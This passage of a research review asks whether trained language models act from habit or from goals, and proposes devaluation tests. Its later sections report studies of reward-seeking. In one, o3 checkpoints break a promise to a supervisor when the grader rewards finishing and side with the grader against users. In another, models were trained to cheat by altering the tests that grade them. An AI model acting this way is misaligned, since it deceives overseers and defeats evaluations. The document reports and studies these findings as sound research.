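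Models that had trained longer in the first stage relearned the positive style faster. The same happened with positive and negative reviews swapped. At the matched checkpoints, before any relearning, the models still gave a higher probability to the reviews from the first stage. The table shows the log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

| Steps in the first stage | Positive reviews first | Negative reviews first |
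| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (original model) | −2.990 | −3.037 |
| 128 | −2.882 | −2.919 |
| 256 | −2.875 | −2.914 |
| 512 | −2.869 | −2.909 |
| 1,024 | −2.863 | −2.902 |

After 1,024 steps on positive reviews, followed by later training that fully reversed the score, a typical token in those reviews was still about 14% more probable than in the original model. If the later training only pulled the model back towards pretraining, the probability should have returned to its original value along with the score, and the length of the first stage should not have mattered. This result tests the elasticity account directly, because that account is framed in terms of compression, which log-probability also measures. Huang and colleagues conclude that a pull towards pretraining is compatible with the results but cannot fully explain them.

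Their own explanation is that the score reflects only the total probability of positive reviews, and not how the model divides that probability among them. Take a model that chooses a single word and has a separate logit for each. Let S be the probability of a positive word, π⁺ the model's distribution among positive words, π⁻ its distribution among negative words, and p the distribution in the training examples. One small step of cloning then changes the score by

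$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\Bigl[(\pi^+ - \pi^-)\cdot p \;-\; S\sum_i (\pi_i^+)^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i (\pi_i^-)^2\Bigr].$$

The first term in the brackets, called the driving force, is larger when the examples match the positive words that the model already prefers. The other terms make up the rebound force, which works against whichever kind of word is dominant and is stronger when the model concentrates on a few words of that kind.

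Suppose the words are "superb", "fun", "dull" and "awful", each with a probability of 25%, and the positive examples use "superb" eight times as often as "fun". The model trains on these examples, and later training brings the combined probability of the two positive words back to 50% but leaves their 8:1 ratio in place. "Superb" now has a probability of 44% and "fun" 6%. The score is the same as at the start, but the next step on the positive examples raises it by 0.163η instead of 0.125η, about 30% more.

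The habit rule would leave this kind of trace. When an animal takes one action, the rule shrinks the strengths of all the others by the same factor, so the ratios among those strengths stay the same. Two animals could therefore behave alike on a coarse measure and still differ in these ratios because they had practiced different things.

Some of the measured trace may have little to do with sentiment, though. The first two stages both used film reviews, and the original model had not been fine-tuned on any. Most of the rise in log-probability comes in the first 128 steps and may only reflect learning how people write reviews. The rise between 128 and 1,024 steps is better evidence, although a longer first stage also gives the model more chance to memorize those reviews. That rise is small, about 0.006 per doubling of training, and looks more like the logarithmic growth in the cloning example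 than like persistence in proportion to practice.

The rebound force also implies that repeating the same response should make a behavior fragile. In another task, Huang and colleagues varied the training replies from a single stock sentence to a wide range of styles. Behavior learned from the narrower sets faded faster, even among models with the same score. If repetition alone made a response durable, that behavior should have faded more slowly.

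### How much reward training overwrites

The later training in these experiments was mostly imitation, and reward training may overwrite less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying many settings for both reward and supervised training. With reward training, using GRPO without a KL penalty, the model learned the new task and kept nearly all of its performance on unrelated benchmarks. When supervised training reached similar scores on the new task, the model lost much more performance on those benchmarks.

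To find out why, they trained a small network to name any even digit when shown a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network originally answers "4" 50% of the time, "8" 29% of the time, "2" 1% of the time, and an odd digit otherwise. Reward training can succeed by dropping the odd answers and scaling up the even ones in proportion, which raises "4" to 62.5%. Copying a demonstrator who always answers "2" would also make the network correct, but it moves all the probability to an answer the network almost never gave. The KL divergence from the original policy is 0.22 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

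Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reward training of this kind converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one. A closely related divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit network and 71% in the language models. When they chose demonstrations that kept the digit network as close as possible to its original policy, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reward training. Cloning a reward-trained model's outputs gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reward training. Forgetting therefore depended on which actions the network trained on, regardless of whether the training signal contained a reward.

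*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference to forgetting. Supervised training on correct answers the model had produced before training began still caused substantial forgetting, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it considerably.

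The size of the gap is now in dispute. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show that it depends heavily on the learning rate and batch size. In one tool-use task, gentler settings lowered supervised training's score on the new task by about 1 percentage point but reduced forgetting of older abilities by 9 points. In one of Chen and colleagues' own experimental setups, Joshi and colleagues found a supervised run that matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but it did not reach the same performance in their test.

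Training a model on its own outputs still helped in a harder task. On questions from the American bar exam, supervised training raised the model's score by 23.3 points and lowered its scores on older abilities by 9.9. A method that trains the model on its own attempts, guided by a copy that has seen the demonstration, raised the exam score by 26.7 points and lowered the older scores by 5.4. Models can also forget a good deal during reward training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes models that kept learning to solve new mathematics problems while losing the ability to solve others, including some from their own training set.

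These comparisons mostly measure whether a model keeps unrelated abilities, not whether its old response to the same situation persists after the goal changes. A model could keep all of its general knowledge while completely replacing its response to one kind of prompt, so the fact that a model forgets little is only indirect evidence that reward training leaves habits in place.

### Practice and reward together

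In the film-review experiments, cloning left a trace that outlasted the behavior and grew with practice, even though cloning contains no reward. This supports one claim that the value-free theory needs. But neither team varied reward while holding practice fixed, so they could not test whether reward adds anything. The results are also consistent with the view that imitation recovers values, since more examples would give the model a firmer estimate of what the writers valued.

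*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that models trained with rewards for beneficial traits kept more of their behavior under later opposing training than versions of the same models from before the reward training. The result doesn't separate the effect of reward from the effect of practice, because the rewarded models had also practiced the behavior more. The paper also cautions that any large amount of reward training might have made the behavior more persistent.

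To help separate the effects of repetition and cached value, researchers could train two copies of a model to give an invented response with the same probability, one through many low-scoring repetitions and the other through a few high-scoring ones. They could then train both copies towards a different response. If each response had its own logit, the two copies would change at the same rate. If the copy with more repetitions took longer to change, that would favor the repetition account. Under a cached-value account, the higher-scoring response should last longer.

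## What a trained model does when an outcome loses its worth

The persistence studies kept training the model towards something new. In a devaluation test, researchers stop training first, then check whether the model still acts to obtain an outcome that has lost its value. Schulz and Scheuber described such a test for a language-model agent in November 2026, but no one had run it.

Some researchers blame compulsive behavior on weak goal-directed control, and others blame it on overly strong habits. In one experiment, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but knew less about which outcome each response earned. They were also more likely to keep responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless. If an agent reproduced this pattern, researchers could look inside it for the cause.

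### A devaluation test for a language model

In the proposed test, an agent earns rewards for its responses to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then devalue an outcome, which they can do silently, by cutting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or openly, by telling the agent that the outcome has lost its worth. The agent gets no feedback during the test, for the same reason that the rat's food dispenser is switched off.

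In the silent version, the model may have no way to detect the devaluation. In reward fine-tuning, the training program uses the score, which is usually not part of the model's input. If the weights are frozen and the score does not appear in the text, changing it from 1 to 0 does not change what the model receives, so even a perfectly goal-directed agent would behave as before. Leaving the weights unfrozen during the devaluation phase may not help either, since GRPO does not update them when every answer scores zero.

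The agent needs an equivalent of the rat getting sick from the pellets. Suppose one response earns red tokens and another earns green ones, and the agent can exchange both for points. In a separate phase, the agent could try to exchange some red tokens and read that they are no longer worth any points. It should not make the response that earns red tokens during this phase, or it could learn directly that the response no longer leads to points.

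### Checking for extrapolation from text

A language model might stop responding because people in its training text would, or continue because that text describes overtrained rats that did. Schulz and Scheuber propose two controls for this.

One check is to have other models forecast the result. Experimenters give at least two models from other developers the text that the tested model will receive and a description of what will be measured. These models predict the result for a person and for a model, under several wordings. If they get the direction and size of the effect right, the result could simply be a continuation of familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after prompts about traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted both changes, although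 all three gave answers denying familiarity with the study.

A forecasting model has no access to what training has put into another model's weights. The second control is therefore a "told copy", the agent as it was before training, with its training history described in the prompt. If this copy reacts to devaluation as the trained agent does, reading about the training was enough to produce the result. The experimenters must first check that the copy can use such a description in another task, because a small model may fail to. Schulz and Scheuber also acknowledge that reading a history and training on it can have different effects, so a difference between the told copy and the trained agent is weaker evidence than a failed forecast.

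Neither control rules out that reward training has strengthened a character the model learned from text, such as a worker who follows a routine without question. Experimenters can test for this by asking a copy without the reward training to play that character and checking whether it behaves the same way.

The behavioral test is better suited to refuting the habit reading than to confirming it. Schulz and Scheuber do not count a result in favor of a theory if forecasting models predicted it, but they count a contrary result against the theory whatever the forecasts were. They expect that forecasting models may well predict the classic habit pattern, in which only the copy with extended training ignores devaluation, because so many texts describe it. If they do, an agent that showed this pattern would lend little support to the habit reading, while one that stopped responding despite extended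 training would still count against it.

### Looking for the habit inside the agent

Schulz and Scheuber argue that behavior alone reveals little in a devaluation task, because the task is simple enough to solve in many ways. An agent may keep earning devalued red tokens because of a strong habit, or because it never learned which response earns them. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore test the agent's knowledge of the outcomes and silence the pathway that leads directly from cue to response. An agent with a strong habit should know the outcomes and become sensitive to devaluation once the pathway is silenced, whereas silencing should not help an agent whose knowledge is poor. Because the input text stays the same, extrapolation from it cannot explain a change in behavior.

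This requires an agent with separate components for habits and goals, which current language models rarely have. The simulated person built by Bao and colleagues does have them, and setting its habit weight to zero would eliminate the effect of habit on its behavior. But because its designers supplied the habits, the result would follow from the design and would not be evidence of what training produces.

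The two-network agent of Moskovitz and colleagues is a better precedent because it learned its default policy. In their test, pressing a lever at first gave a reward of 1 half the time, while "leisure" always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped giving any reward and the average reward for leisure rose to 0.6. The researchers measured how often the agent still pressed after another 750 trials. Since the agent kept learning during those trials, its persistence shows how slowly training removed the old behavior, not how a frozen policy would respond to information about an outcome. The maze experiment of Han, Doya and colleagues came closer to a true devaluation test, but its agents received the new goal directly, so they did not have to connect an action with an outcome that had lost its value.

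### Separating repetition from reward

Schulz and Scheuber leave the repetition theory out of their comparison because it predicts the same results as excess habit. An agent that trains for longer repeats its responses more often and also collects more rewards, so either the repetition or the rewards could explain why it keeps responding after the outcome loses its worth.

A proposed experiment could separate practice from value in a language model, as Nebe and colleagues did in people. Researchers would start with two identical copies of a pretrained model. They would train the first by reward on the token game and record every situation it met and every response it gave, including mistakes. They would then train the second on that record, in the same order, using the ordinary cloning loss and no scores. Both copies would have practiced the same responses, but only the first would have learned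 from rewards. The researchers would then freeze both copies, tell them that red tokens are worthless, and test them without feedback.

The record should show which tokens each response earned but leave out scores and praise, which would give the cloned copy information about reward. Even then, a copy might not learn what each response earns, because both kinds of training adjust only the responses and do not train the model to predict the tokens. The researchers could run the test twice, adding a reminder of which response earns which token the second time. If a copy stops only after the reminder, it had persisted because it did not know what each response earned, not out of habit.

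The copies may also respond at different rates before devaluation, because reward training and cloning change the weights by different amounts. A fair comparison therefore measures how far the log-odds of responding fall in each copy. For example, if the rewarded copy drops from 95% to 60% and the cloned copy from 90% to 42%, the log-odds fall by about 2.5 in both. The two copies are then equally sensitive to devaluation, even though the cloned copy dropped by 48 percentage points and the rewarded copy by 35.

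The table gives the predictions for copies that know which response earns the red tokens and have learned that these are now worthless.

| Account | Rewarded copy | Cloned copy | Effect of longer training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value-free habit | Keeps responding | Keeps responding about as much | Both copies persist more |
| Cached value learned from reward | Keeps responding | Has no cached value to sustain the response | Little change once the value has settled |
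| Goal-directed action | Stops | Stops | Both copies still stop |

The cloned copy matters most for the repetition theory. If it persisted as much as the rewarded copy, and both persisted more after longer training, repetition would be enough to explain the result. If only the rewarded copy persisted, reward would have added something. However, someone who believes that imitation recovers values could argue that the cloned copy has cached values too. That version of the cached-value account also predicts that both copies persist, so this experiment could not distinguish it from the repetition theory.

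The rewarded copy might also stop while the cloned copy continues, and none of the three accounts predicts both results. That would mean reward training had made the model more responsive to outcomes, while imitation had left it with something more like a habit.

### Copies with the same answers and different rewards

Schulz (2026) compared pairs of this kind in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, though without devaluing anything. Schulz trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which the model chose A or B twice in a row. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Researchers used this design in the 1960s to study learned helplessness in pairs of dogs, in which one dog could end its electric shocks and the other could not.

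Both copies in each pair then learned a new task. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned it faster in all eight pairs, gaining on average 4.02 percentage points more expected reward, after subtracting a small penalty for some answers. But they had also practiced different answers from their counterparts. To measure the effect of this practice, Schulz trained clones on those copies' answers, in the same order but without the rewards. Compared with copies that had done no reward learning in the game, the clones gained 3.35 points more and the copies they imitated gained 3.81 more. Imitating the answers therefore reproduced about 88% of the benefit.

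In a second experiment, both copies trained on identical answers written in advance and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed the same pair of answers, while the other's were unrelated to what it answered. The first copy learned an unfamiliar three-step task faster in all 16 pairs of copies, by an average of 8.67 points. The habit rule alone cannot explain this, because identical actions should have left both copies with identical habits.

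This doesn't show that the models stored values. The rewards determined which answers training made more likely, so different rewards were bound to change the weights differently. Schulz also leaves open whether the advantage depends on reward at all, or only on training that consistently pushes the answers in one direction, as cloning would. And a model that learns a new task quickly may still give answers that lead to a worthless outcome.

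*Alignment by Socialization* proposes another comparison of supervised and reward training, using tasks that pair a goal with a rule of conduct. The supervised models would learn to predict which action was rewarded, so reward would influence both kinds of training. The experiment would test whether the models' behavior persists through later training that rewards only finishing the task. It could show whether one kind of training produces more durable behavior, but it would not separate the effects of repetition from those of reward, which a clone trained on the full record could do.

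### Signs of stored value

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that reward training need not leave the model with an internal estimate of value, because the training program can use the reward to change the weights directly. The cached-value account assumes that reward training does leave the model with such an estimate.

Some models seem to represent the value of their options. Williams describes an experiment in which researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B that tracked how much the model preferred each task. Pushing the activity along this direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. But removing the direction left its ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the direction is at most part of what determines them. The researchers found no such steering effect in a larger Qwen model.

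Reward training may strengthen such a representation. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-4B before and after reward training in a text maze. The researchers compared the moves the model announced in the turns before good outcomes with those it announced before bad ones. Removing a direction associated with good and bad outcomes from the model's activity reduced the difference between the two sets of moves by 1.8% in the original model and by 19.3% in the trained one. After training, value-related activity also predicted the reward still to come more accurately.

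This fits the cached-value account better than a theory in which training leaves only habits, but a model that recalculates the value of each outcome could produce the same result. Devaluing one of the maze's rewards would help distinguish cached values from recalculated ones, because only a model that recalculates should change its behavior at once.

### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

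The nearest existing evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment that changed models' beliefs about what earns a high score. The paper distinguishes a model that has only learned to act in ways that score well from one that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Only the second should change its behavior when its belief about the grader changes.

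The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how far each followed the grader's style.

The documents described users and the grader as having conflicting preferences. If they had described only the grader's preference, a model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing and followed the style to please them. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might not have believed such unlikely claims, or might have recognized the test. The documents never showed AI models acting on the preferences, so the copies could not learn the behavior by imitating it.

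Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader.

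They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reward-training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed much less over the run when the conflict in the documents was between two of the other parties, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints were just better at using what they had read. The trend was clear in the short Python tasks but mixed in two of the other three main sets.

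The most striking result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
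| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time with one set of documents, which was close to its rate before it read any. The rate was 9% with the set that said the grader rewarded honesty, even though that set also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. A habit of finishing the task no matter what should have kept the rate high with both sets.

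This is close to devaluation, because the model learned separately that an action would no longer earn a high score, and then changed its action. Overtrained rats become less sensitive to this kind of information, whereas o3 became more sensitive to it as its reward training went on. A simple cached value wouldn't explain the change either, because the model had not yet received a lower score for taking the action.

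As with the spoiled stew, if defenders of the habit reading count the grader's wishes as just another cue, their theory no longer predicts that the behavior will persist.

Training directly for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to alter the tests that graded them. When Højmark and colleagues reversed the grader's supposed preference about one feature of coding style, the share of answers using that feature changed by 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and by 86 in the version trained to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the share changed by 2 points in the original and by 15 in the trained version.

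These results do not show how a model trained only by imitation would behave, because even the earliest o3 checkpoint had some reward training. The later checkpoints had also had more practice at coding. The evidence for the trend comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks. The weights were not frozen, since the researchers had to fine-tune the models to change their beliefs, and the fine-tuning may have had other effects.

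No clone has been tested for comparison. Researchers could make one by training a copy of the early checkpoint to imitate the outputs o3 produced during the rest of its reward training. They could then give the clone and the late checkpoint the same documents. If the clone also began to follow the grader, practice at producing those outputs would be enough to explain the trend. If the clone kept its usual behavior regardless of what the grader was described as favoring, the difference would have to come from learning by reward.
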